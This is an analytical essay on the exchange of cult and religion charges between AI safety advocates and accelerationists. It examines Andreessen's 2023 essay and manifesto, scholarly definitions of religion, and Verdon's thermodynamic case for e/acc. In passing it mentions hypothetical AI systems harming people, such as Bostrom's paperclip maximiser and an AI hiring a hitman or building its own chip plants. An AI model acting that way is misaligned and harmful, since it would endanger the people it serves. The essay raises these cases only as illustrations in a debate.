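# The claim that accelerationists and AI labs, not AI safety advocates, are the real techno-religion

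## The cult charge against AI safety and the forms a reply can take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are working towards both, and people who take the prospect seriously disagree about whether to hurry.

AI safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that governments and companies should slow it, regulate it or make it safe first. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's systems possible, is among the best known. "We're trying to wake people up," the National Catholic Reporter quoted him as saying. Opponents call this camp "doomers". Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little regulation. Some of them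 belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and whose arguments draw on thermodynamics and markets. Some of the people who warn about AI also build it, so the two camps don't divide into critics and builders.

Accelerationists have often called AI safety advocates a cult, usually a doomsday cult. Some safety advocates, and some critics who belong to neither camp, reply that the accelerationists and the AI companies are the ones with a religion. Logicians call a reply that turns an accusation back on the accuser tu quoque, Latin for "you too." People use this reply to prove different things, and it supports some of them better than others, so textbooks oversimplify when they list it as a fallacy, as they usually do.

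### Andreessen's essay

The best-known version of the cult charge appears in an essay that the investor Marc Andreessen published on June 6, 2023, on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Rachel Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington".

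Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, divides people who want AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms economists take from American Prohibition. Baptists sincerely believe that new laws will prevent a disaster ("Strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). Bootleggers expect to profit from the laws. In AI, he means chief executives who want the government to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. He adds that anyone who receives a salary or a grant for spreading AI panic is probably a Bootlegger too. He argues that the Bootleggers usually win, as the big banks did after the financial reforms of 2010.

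He then promises to consider both groups' arguments "on their merits", and he does offer two arguments against the fear that AI will kill everyone. The first is that the fear rests on a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. Evolution has not primed it to fight for survival, so he calls the idea that it will acquire a motive to kill "a superstitious handwave". The second is that the believers have no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. Both arguments have some substance, but the first misses much of what safety advocates fear. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example, a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything else in doing so, without needing a survival instinct or malice.

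Andreessen then turns to motives. He writes that some people who warn about AI want credit for the importance of their own work, and some are paid to worry. His remaining explanation is that "AI risk" has become a cult, with fringe characters, real industry experts and wealthy donors, among them the disgraced cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. He writes that California is famous for cults and names EST, the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. He says "AI risk" members show a "full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs" and sound extreme because they have whipped themselves into a frenzy.

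What are the behaviours? His text does not list them. He does link to other people's writing, including a personal account of life at and around two Bay Area organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. Evidence of that kind, about how particular groups treat their members, is what a charge of cultism most needs, and he leaves it behind a link. In the essay itself he argues from doctrine. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the expectation of a near and total transformation of the world, and fills it in with bracketed additions:

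- for the coming transformation of society, he writes in the arrival of AI;
- for the dramatic events that alone can change the world, he writes in AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear strikes;
- for the purified world that follows, he writes in AI bans again;
- for the reward of the believers, he writes in being "acknowledged to have been correct all along".

The definition fits safety advocates only loosely. Millenarians look forward to the dramatic events because they bring in the new world. Safety advocates want to prevent or delay the transformation, and banning a technology would hardly purify the world. Some advocates also hope for a golden age once somebody has built a safe superintelligence, and the definition fits them better. The call for airstrikes comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay,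 objects that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky as typical.

Jacobs also objects to the whole passage because shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question of whether AI will kill us. He is a useful witness because he has no stake in the doomers being right and sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. He is a little unfair to say that Andreessen only calls names, since Andreessen also makes arguments about category errors and testing, but the cult passage makes those arguments no stronger or weaker. Andreessen returned to the theme in a manifesto later in 2023 and in a 2026 post about an "apocalypse cult".

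### What scholars mean by "religion" and "cult"

Whether either camp is a religion depends heavily on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* sorts definitions into two families. Substantive definitions are based on what people believe in. For the anthropologist Edward Tylor, writing in 1871, religion was "belief in spiritual beings". Later scholars, including William James and Clifford Geertz, widened this to include belief in an underlying impersonal order, such as karma or the Dao. Functional definitions are based on what a way of life does for people, whatever they believe. Émile Durkheim counted as religion any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. Paul Tillich counted whatever concern dominates and organises a person's values.

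Neither AI camp qualifies as a religion on Tylor's definition, since neither worships spirits. The e/acc doctrine that the universe itself favours growth comes closer to what James and Geertz meant by religion. Both camps can easily qualify on a functional definition, but so can nationalism, Marxism, capitalism and celebrity fandom, all of which scholars have described in these terms. A person who calls AI safety a religion in the functional sense may well be right, but the label is uninformative because it applies to almost any group that shares a strong concern.

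"Cult" is a worse term because it doesn't distinguish strange beliefs from harmful conduct. Sociologists once used it neutrally for small, new religious groups. After the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978, the public came to associate it with manipulation and danger, and many scholars now prefer "new religious movement". Inform, a British charity that researches such groups, describes its field as "minority and alternative religious and/or spiritual movements". Andreessen himself concedes that many cults are harmless, and his examples range from a self-improvement course to a gang of murderers. Anyone worried about harm can ask, without using the word, whether leaders control members' money, cut them off from their families, or punish those who leave.

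Scholars were comparing AI with religion long before 2023. The historian David Noble published *The Religion of Technology* in 1997, and the newsletter The Convivial Society draws on it to discuss AI in *Apocalyptic AI*. In 2008 and 2010 Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, wrote about what he called "apocalyptic AI". He studied two optimists, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that intelligence would spread through the universe and that people would merge with machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in CDAMM, a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Susannah Crockford summarises Geraci's finding that these technologists shared several features with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. Both groups divide history into a bad old age and a perfect new one, with a clean break between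 them, and both expect purified bodies. But the technologists see the present as ignorant and inadequate rather than wicked, and they expect evolution, not God, to bring the change.

Crockford applies "technological millenarianism" both to hopes of a golden age and to fears of destruction. CDAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), in the same dictionary, extends the term to secular movements. More recently, Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies the comparison to the techno-utopian promise that technology will mend the world, the body and the mind. Scholars had described the hopeful side in these terms fifteen years before Andreessen wrote, so critics who say that the builders of AI have a religion are not simply reusing his word against him.

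### Three ways to answer

Suppose an accelerationist calls a safety advocate a cultist, and the advocate answers, "You're the one with a religion." The advocate could mean any of three things.

An excuse reply uses the counter-accusation to dismiss the charge. This fails because if safety advocates do belong to a cult, they belong to it whatever accelerationists believe. At most, the reply can show that the accuser is a hypocrite. That is a fair point about whether anyone should take lectures from him, but it doesn't refute the charge.

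A parity argument is more modest and can be valid. The advocate takes the accuser's own test for a cult and shows that the accuser meets it too. Either both sides are cults, or the test is bad. In both cases, the test cannot show which side is right about AI. The argument works only if the accuser actually uses that test and the advocate applies it equally strictly to both sides. The accuser can rebut it by pointing to a relevant difference between them.

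Andreessen's essay fits his own definition only in part. He opens by announcing "good news", promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", and calls the development of AI a moral obligation. If machines replaced all human labour, he writes, the economy would spiral up to a "material utopia". This is certainly a coming transformation after which all things are changed. But he describes no cataclysm and no group of devout believers, and the utopia appears in a thought experiment that he closes with "We should be so lucky."

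Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who mostly agrees with Andreessen, pressed him on this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded the same month. Andreessen had called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the doomers' "catechism urtext". He had also said that their movement began with utopian hopes of a "singularity", in which computers outgrow human understanding, and that doom was the same idea inverted. He rejected both versions in favour of humility and small steps. Thompson replied that Andreessen was himself unconstrained about AI's benefits. Andreessen answered that he expected gains to arrive gradually and from many directions, a real difference that weakens the parity argument on millenarianism.

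The argument is stronger when applied to his other tests. If income from AI panic makes a person a probable Bootlegger, income from AI should count as well, and Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures in TIME. On testable hypotheses, when Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said he would be alarmed if an AI began building its own chip plants or hired a hitman to kill him. These are tests of a sort, but they would give a result only after the harm had begun. Both sides are forecasting something that has not happened, and both find it hard to say in advance what would refute them.

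Direct criticism is a claim about the opponent's beliefs that would matter even if nobody had called AI safety a cult. The computer scientist Cal Newport provides an example in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, whose title makes clear that he is no ally of the doomers. Writing about an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, he calls the conduct behind it negligent and suggests that the people responsible justified it by the larger goal of "summoning a digital God". His claim needs evidence that people at the companies hold such a belief and that it drives what they do. For the second point, he relies on conversations with sources connected to the companies, and he allows that commercial motives may also have played a part.

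One sentence can serve any of the three purposes, and only the argument around it shows which. Later in 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* that the backlash against the AI-risk "cult" was "turning into its own religion of the engineers". A reader could take this as an excuse, a parity argument or a criticism in its own right.

### Why resemblance does not settle the matter

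The source of an idea does not determine whether it is true, yet all of these exchanges rest on the assumption that looking like a religion counts against a belief. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe expanded from a single dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Measurements of radiation left over from the early universe later persuaded nearly all of them. Fervor is no better guide to whether a belief is true, since people can be fervent about true beliefs too.

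Resemblance could still be evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how much. The numbers here are invented. Say that 30 in every 100 movements whose forecasts come true have religious features, such as prophets and a promised break in history, and that 30 in every 100 movements whose forecasts fail have them too. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (share with religious features among failed forecasts) ÷ (share with religious features among correct forecasts)

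Here it is 30 ÷ 30, or 1. Seeing the features should change nobody's mind, because they turn up just as often either way.

Now say that the features are twice as common where forecasts fail, 60 in 100 against 30. The ratio is 2, and the odds that a forecast is wrong double. A reader who thought a movement as likely to be right as wrong should now give it one chance in three. But if both AI camps have the features, both pay. Take a reader who starts by giving the safety advocates' catastrophe a 10% chance, the accelerationists' abundance 30%, and some third outcome 60%, and who treats the two movements as separate pieces of evidence:

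| What happens | Chance before | Chance that both movements would have religious features | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 30% × 60% = 18% | 6.25% |
| Abundance | 30% | 60% × 30% = 18% | 18.75% |
| Neither | 60% | 60% × 60% = 36% | 75% |

Abundance is still three times as likely as catastrophe. Only the view that both camps are wrong has become more likely. Either camp could gain on the other only by showing that the other has the features to a greater degree, or that the features count more heavily against it.

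Nobody knows the true ratio. The long record of failed prophecies of doom suggests that it is above 1, and groups that punish doubt are probably slow to correct their mistakes. But people who are right about an emergency also recruit, organise and talk about enormous stakes. The record is also biased, because nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction. A reader who has already discounted a forecast for being extreme should not discount it again for sounding religious, as extreme forecasts do.

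The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan gives the question its fullest treatment in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, an essay published in Noema magazine in February 2024. Moynihan was a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he is not neutral about whether the danger deserves attention. He nonetheless readily grants that both camps resemble religions. He writes that both expect a threshold beyond which everything recognisably human may dissolve, and that their quarrel repeats an old Christian one between those who dread perfection and those who want to rush it. He likens the accelerationists to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who hoped to become godlike by throwing off moral restraint. He compares the safety advocates' fear of a superintelligence without human values to late medieval theologians' worry about a God whose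 power had no limits.

Moynihan then turns to a dispute between two German philosophers. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was only Christian eschatology, the doctrine of how history ends, in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which developed as the promised end kept failing to arrive. But Christianity had left behind questions about the final purpose of history, and people stretched the new idea to answer them. Moynihan sides with Blumenberg. On this view, the task is to find the point at which people start using a sensible idea for religious purposes.

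He also distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. An apocalypse fulfills the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends that order and leaves a physical world without values. This weakens Andreessen's use of the Wikipedia definition, because extinction would leave nobody to live in a purified world or be proved correct.

Moynihan concludes that the echoes should make people vigilant but do not show that the risk is unreal. He warns about the hope, which he finds on the safety side, that a safe AGI would supply final answers to every human problem and that someone should then lock them in for good. This hope seems to him a leftover of the Christian millennium. He also finds it in his own 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, which closed with thoughts on the ultimate triumph of intellect over nature. He now believes he was overstretching there.

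## Effective accelerationism's appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism is a good test of Moynihan's approach because its founder starts from a result in statistical physics and ends with claims about where history is going and what people should do about it. Critics who call accelerationists the real believers often quote those claims.

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes identified him in late 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In July 2022 he posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, point-form notes that he called "quickly put together". It would be unfair to hold every phrase in them against him, but he repeated the argument at length in December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.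 The physicist Steve Hsu spent about 23 minutes discussing the "EAC Physics Framework" with him in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded for a documentary film.

### From waste heat to the "technocapital singularity"

The notes rely on two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or food. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of matter fit what an observer sees, and it rises as free energy degrades into waste heat. Verdon's chain of claims runs as follows:

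1. Life began through "dissipative adaptation", a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. Verdon describes it as matter rearranging itself to extract energy from its surroundings, so as to preserve and copy itself.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
3. Living things replicate because more of them can burn more free energy. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
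4. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale.
5. States and companies are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism sends resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, an idea that Verdon traces to the philosopher Nick Land.

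Up to this point Verdon claims only to describe the world, but he then gives his movement a goal. He writes that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and hastening its "asymptotic limit", the state it tends towards, which he calls the technocapital singularity. The movement also aims to follow the "will of the universe" by embracing a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. The quotation marks around "will of the universe" are his own, so he may intend a figure of speech. He adds that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that he is a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars.

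Verdon switches between entropy and utility. He explains which futures the universe favours by describing how matter turns free energy into entropy, which physicists can measure. But in his sentence about the "will of the universe", civilisations turn free energy into "utility", which depends on what somebody wants. He never connects the two, and burning down a library produces a lot of entropy while destroying something people value.

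### The odds of running the film backwards

England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming every particle in a system as it gives off heat to surroundings at a steady temperature, and then playing the film backwards. Newton's laws allow both films. Crooks's relation gives the odds of one against the other:

P(reverse) ÷ P(forward) = e^(−Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the forward process releases into the surroundings, and T is their absolute temperature. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy, so kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random thermal motion. P(reverse) is the chance of seeing the process in reverse if the system starts from its final arrangement with every velocity reversed and any outside force also runs backwards.

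*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates the relation with billiards. It is the most detailed test of Verdon's physics. The forum is popular with AI safety advocates and the essayist openly disagrees with e/acc, but readers can check the arithmetic. A 0.17 kg ball moving at 1 metre per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.17 × 1² = 0.085 joules, and friction with the cloth turns all of it into heat as the ball stops. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so Q/kT is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The odds that the atoms of the cloth will return the heat and send the ball back the way it came are about e^(−2×10¹⁹), a decimal with some nine billion billion zeros after the point before any other digit.

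When a molecular event releases only one kT of heat, its reverse is e⁻¹, or 37%, as likely as the event itself. Such changes therefore reverse all the time, whereas changes that release a lot of heat last.

### England's result

Crooks's relation holds however hard an outside force drives the system, which made it useful to England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He wanted to know which outcome a driven system will probably reach. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a large number of particles in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings at a constant temperature, while an outside force that varies over time does work on them. After a set time the particles could be in condition A or condition B. The three physicists apply Crooks's relation to the likely paths to A, do the same for B, and divide one result by the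 other. With some simplifying assumptions, they get:

ln[P(A) ÷ P(B)] = ln(Ω_A ÷ Ω_B) + ln(R_A ÷ R_B) + (Ψ_A − Ψ_B) − (Φ_A − Φ_B)

If the right-hand side is positive, A is the likelier outcome. Each term has its own effect:

- Ω is the amount of room an outcome has, or roughly the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that outcome. This term favours disorder, because there are more ways to be disordered.
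- R is the chance of going back to the start in the same time, along the reverse of the likely paths. It seems odd that an outcome should gain from being easy to leave, but a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions. The term favours outcomes within easy reach.
- Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, in units of kT. A driven system can release more heat if it absorbs more work from the outside force.
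- Φ reflects how much that heat varies from one path to another, and it counts against an outcome. If the heat follows a bell curve, Φ is half the variance.

Dissipative adaptation comes from the last two terms. Among outcomes that are equally disordered and equally easy to reach, the most likely are those that form by reliably absorbing and releasing large amounts of energy. Some arrangements of particles resonate with the outside force, as a swing does with well-timed pushes, and absorb more energy from it. A structure that formed this way may look adapted to its surroundings even if it has no ancestors.

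Perunov and his co-authors show the mechanism in a toy model. A particle sits in the middle of three positions in a row, with equal energy barriers on each side, and hops left as often as right. Then an outside force makes the left barrier and the energy of the left position rise and fall together. The particle mostly jumps left when the barrier is low. It lands where the energy is also low, releases the difference as heat, and must cross a full-height barrier to return. In their formulas, if the barrier is ten times kT and the force raises and lowers it by up to half its height, a jump to the left is about 148 times as likely as a jump to the right when the left barrier is lowest, and about 27 times as likely when averaged over a whole cycle.

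Heat alone doesn't produce this drift. A driven system can also give off heat while going round in circles, and then Φ grows as fast as Ψ and cancels it. Perunov and colleagues therefore warn that following the paths with the highest average heat "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome". Verdon leaves this qualification out. He is right that the heat term acts exponentially, because the equation gives a logarithm, but so do all the others. Some invented numbers show how the terms can pull against each other when A is an intricate structure and B is a mess:

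| Term | Contribution to A's advantage over B |
|---|---|
| Room for different arrangements (Ω) | −40 |
| Ease of reaching the outcome (R) | −10 |
| Average heat released (Ψ) | +60 |
| Unevenness of that heat (Φ) | −20 |
| Total | −10 |

The structure releases far more heat than the mess but is about 22,000 times less likely. If the heat were steadier and the fourth entry were −5, the total would be +5, and the structure would be about 148 times more likely. A physicist needs all four numbers to predict which of the two will appear. The revised version that Perunov and colleagues published in Physical Review X in 2016 defines the terms somewhat differently, but it also has four terms with opposing effects.

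### How little the result predicts

England himself gave a strong reading of his work before Verdon did. In an early Scientific American profile, he suggested that the origin and evolution of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill." The 2014 paper is more careful. Its equation follows from accepted physics, but the three physicists call the step from toy models to large collections of matter a plausibility argument. They cite as support their own simulation of a chemical mixture and an experiment in which silver nanorods came to resonate with the coloured light under which they assembled.

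Physicists have not settled how far the idea goes. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), a review, describes it as "still somewhat controversial" and quotes a case in which a driven system becomes worse at absorbing work. England's own example is a goblet that resonates until it shatters, leaving shards that absorb very little. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) extends the idea to one simple quantum system, and refers to an "ongoing debate" over whether thermodynamics or the speed of different transitions does more to organise driven matter. If this is unsettled for one small quantum system, nobody can confidently apply the hypothesis to civilisations. In *Dissipate to replicate* (2015), the physicist Mark Buchanan observed that growing economies use more energy overall even as they become more efficient, which fits England's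 picture "at least crudely". He answered "Who knows" to his own question of whether a general principle of thermodynamics lies behind this.

Verdon's reading also requires England's result to apply to the whole universe, which it does not. England's equation describes systems that an outside force supplies with usable energy, such as a shaken Petri dish or the sunlit Earth. As the LessWrong essayist points out, nothing outside the universe does work on it, as far as anyone knows. Under ordinary thermodynamics, the universe uses up its free energy and cools towards thermal equilibrium, in which nothing lives. England's mathematics therefore does not imply a universal "thermodynamic bias" towards greater civilisations.

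A defender could limit the claim to the Earth, and Verdon does describe life as a response to the Sun's energy. The essayist replies by imagining a tree and its soil inside a force field that only radiation can cross. The tree stores some of the sunlight as sugar and later burns the sugar, and eventually all the energy leaves as heat. Without the tree, the sunlight would warm the soil and still leave as heat. The heat term therefore gives the tree no significant advantage, and the tree eventually dies and rots.

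The same goes for the planet. Mercury gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit. Its radius is 0.38 times the Earth's, so it presents about 0.14 times the area to the Sun and receives between 0.7 and 1.5 times as much sunlight in total. It has no life, yet it turns that sunlight into heat about as well as the Earth does. The Earth's chemistry, temperature and history make it different, and these enter the equation only through its other terms, which nobody can calculate for a planet. Reflection complicates the comparison a little, since pale ground sends some light back into space, but a lifeless surface can still absorb more sunlight than a living one, as fresh asphalt does compared with a meadow.

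On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said that a person is far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. This is true of the two considered alone, but the energy in the person's food came from sunlight captured by plants, and that sunlight would have become heat sooner if it had struck bare stone. Life mostly delays the heat and uses the energy in the meantime.

If producing entropy were the measure of a good future, dropping matter into black holes would be better than building a civilisation. By the essayist's calculation, dropping a mass of nutrients into any realistic black hole creates more entropy than letting bacteria multiply on it. Black holes account for far more of the universe's entropy than stars do, and living things account for almost none of it.

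The hypothesis also doesn't cover most of what Verdon wants it to explain. England and his co-authors suggest that sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes may form through dissipation, and they stress that their argument doesn't refer to self-replication. They also write that their account becomes the same as Darwin's for things that copy themselves, which gives Verdon some support on evolution. Their account has no term for intelligence, markets or consciousness. Verdon calls consciousness "a simple phase transition", while England avoids the word because it is too loaded, Allison Eck reported in *How Do You Say Life in Physics*, a profile of him in Nautilus.

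England does not appear to have commented publicly on e/acc. The closest he has come is his response to *Origin*, a 2017 Dan Brown novel in which a billionaire futurist uses the work of a physicist named Jeremy England to show that science has made God irrelevant. *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*, in Jewish Review of Books, recounts that England, an observant Jew, objected in The Wall Street Journal that Brown had misunderstood what the research implied for religion. He argued that physics is one language for describing the world and cannot express everything that matters about human life. His argument does not address AI policy, but it is hard to reconcile with attempts to derive a purpose for humanity from his equation.

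### From "is" to "ought"

Even if physics did favour growth, it would not follow that people ought to help. That conclusion also requires a premise about what is good. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals tend to move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step.

A reader commenting on Verdon's notes imagines a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines, because the "will of the universe" is that her nutrients should return to the soil and feed younger living things. The doctor then explains how nitrogen moves through an ecosystem. The woman would have good reason to find another doctor even if everything this one said were accurate.

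The LessWrong essayist adds that high infant mortality was once natural, and people overcame it. People don't have to choose to obey gravity, and if the drive towards growth were a similar law, it would need no movement to support it. Verdon plainly thinks people can slow growth, since he founded e/acc to oppose those who want to.

On the podcast, Verdon supplied the missing premise. The process that produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going", he said, and people have a kind of responsibility to extend it because it brought them here. This states the value openly, but the reason is weak, because the same process produced smallpox, which nobody felt a responsibility to extend. Verdon uses a better premise when he says that people cooperate more while the pie is growing. Most people would agree that growth has made human lives better. But then human welfare, not thermodynamics,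 is the reason to accelerate, and anyone may ask whether a particular technology serves it.

Verdon could avoid Hume's gap by appealing to prudence. He argues that a static system eventually loses to an adaptive one, so a society that suppresses change will fall behind, whatever it values. This gives anyone who wants their society to last a reason to consider his argument. But the argument is about competition between companies and countries, so it needs evidence about them. For instance, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and those that moved first did not collapse. Whether governments could restrain AI in the same way is a hard question, and it cannot be answered using Crooks's relation.

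Some critics think arguing over the thermodynamics misses the point. In *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggests that accelerationists noticed that the things they liked went together with some measurable quantity, came to treat that quantity as the goal, and finally favored it over those things. The commenter suspects that a committed accelerationist would accept this description but say that entropy is the true goal and love and friendship are the deviation. This is speculation about other people's psychology, and Verdon's talk of human flourishing is evidence against it in his case. Another commenter, who works with thermodynamics, sees no connection between the second law and a social mission, and advises the movement to argue from plain optimism about technology.

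### The case for markets and variety

The notes contain a second, much better argument that does not depend on the universe having a goal. Verdon holds that no central authority can steer a complex society well, and that people running many competing experiments will find good uses for a new technology sooner than a planner will.

He rests part of the case on a theorem of the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, according to which the average fitness of a population rises at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. Growing firms provide a simple version:

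yearly change in the average growth rate ≈ variance of the growth rates

If half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2% a year and the other half of firms growing at 6%, the average growth rate is 4%. The faster firms make up a larger share of the economy each year, so the average rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year. If every firm grew at 4%, the average would stay at 4%. Verdon concludes that regulators who make everyone do things the same way are removing the variation that selection acts on.

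Verdon's other reasons concern what a regulator can know. He argues that information decays as it travels up a hierarchy, and that the people at the top rely on simple models of a complex, unstable system. If someone corrupts the top, everything below it suffers. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against economic planning in 1945, and many economists accept a good part of it without relying on dissipative adaptation. Applying the argument to AI on the podcast, Verdon said that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power", because a regulator can always demand a little more safety and a little more surveillance to achieve it. He wants open-source developers to stay free to work, and he expects the market to produce reliable AI because customers will want it.

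To answer this, safety advocates have to explain why AI is an exception, not just laugh at the "will of the universe". Fisher's theorem suggests one reason. Selection improves the average only if the population survives its failures. When a bad restaurant closes, its customers eat elsewhere, but a failed AI experiment that harmed everyone could leave no population for selection to improve. The theorem also defines fitness as success at multiplying, so a firm that grows by dumping its waste in a river counts as fit. And rules can prevent particular disasters without steering the whole system, as aviation rules keep aircraft apart without controlling where airlines fly.

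The strength of these replies depends on how likely an irreversible AI disaster is, which the two camps already disagreed about. They may be closer on method than their slogans suggest. Verdon told Fridman that between centralisation and decentralisation "the real optimum is always somewhere in the middle", and that he was pushing one way because others were pushing the other. That view is compatible with supporting some regulation.

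E/acc's market argument can stand without the cosmic purpose it draws from physics, but its founder, Verdon, has not separated the two. He describes the movement as a thin framework from which others can make their own versions, and mentions one by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, that seeks a middle ground with AI safety. Yet when he summed up what all versions share, he named the thermodynamic process and the idea that it is good, and called this "the core thesis."

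### Religion, teleology or bad physics

The most accurate name for the doctrine is "teleology", the view that nature is directed towards a goal. Verdon's argument depends on the universe having aims. Physicists often say that a system "wants" to reach some state without meaning it literally, and a fair reader should allow Verdon the same shorthand when he says that the universe "wants to produce more entropy". But a statistical bias alone gives nobody more reason for "leaning into" it than for resisting it. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a similar claim from another of the movement's manifestos, that "the universe itself is an optimization process creating life which constantly expands."

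The doctrine rests on physics that Verdon has stretched well past its limits, but some sympathisers' support may not depend on that physics. In Turing Church's newsletter post *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a futurist agrees that people should "align with the will of the universe", but thinks that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. He accepts the conclusion while doubting that the science behind it is ready.

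The doctrine fits William James's broad definition of religion fairly well, since Verdon wants people to believe in a cosmic order and act in line with it. But he presents that order as something physicists can measure, asks for no worship, and treats much of the religious talk as a joke. He also invites people to leave and start rival versions. The religious label is defensible for the thermodynamic doctrine, but it doesn't fit someone who supports e/acc because they distrust regulators.

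A safety advocate who quotes the "will of the universe" only to show that the other side has a religion too is offering an excuse. Direct criticism of two claims would be more useful to policymakers. One is Verdon's claim that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence, a highly capable system with no consciousness, because it would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. England's equation does not support this, and the LessWrong essayist notes that the best possible replicator might be a mindless maker of paperclips. A government that relaxed its safety rules because of Verdon's claim would be making a mistake, even if his reasons were entirely secular.

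The other is his lack of allegiance to biological life. He writes that wanting to keep intelligence in human form will one day look like believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. But no measurement could show that people should be content to give way to machines, the way astronomers could show that the Earth moves. Voters may reasonably want to know whether the people building AI, or advising governments on it, share his view.

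## The exchange of cult charges in late 2023

In October 2023, four months after calling AI safety a cult, Marc Andreessen gave Verdon's movement its most prominent endorsement. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he declared a belief in "accelerationism" and named Beff Jezos and his pseudonymous co-founder, Bayeslord, among the "patron saints" of technological optimism. Over the following months, accelerationists and AI safety advocates accused each other of cultism and worse. Two proposed debates fell through before a third went ahead.

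### The manifesto as a creed

The manifesto runs to 5,200 words in 15 parts, with so many line breaks that Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, compared it to a poem. Henry Farrell compared it to the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of Christian belief. In The Economist in December, he counted 113 uses of "we believe".

Other religious language supports Farrell's reading. Andreessen says he has come to bring "the good news", calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", and promises that anyone who reads the patron saints will become a techno-optimist too. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he describes the people who hold those ideas as "captured" and needing help to escape. Farrell also points out that the list of saints begins with Beff Jezos, but only because the list is alphabetical and Verdon's Twitter handle starts with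 an @ sign.

Most of the "we believe" statements in Andreessen's manifesto are claims from free-market economics. He believes that wages rise with productivity, that prices carry information no planner has, and that trade benefits both sides. Economists can test such claims, and many accept them. Manifestos are by nature lists of beliefs, and the American Declaration of Independence also lists what its signers hold to be true. Andreessen also argues that the best moral defence of markets is that they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

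Andreessen's manifesto comes closer than his June essay to meeting the definition of millenarianism he had used against AI safety advocates. He expects an "intelligence takeoff", wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", and looks forward to 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets. But he also says that he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, and that the upward spiral has been running for hundreds of years. That fits the gradual progress he described to Ben Thompson in June, so the argument that he is as millenarian as the people he criticized is still incomplete.

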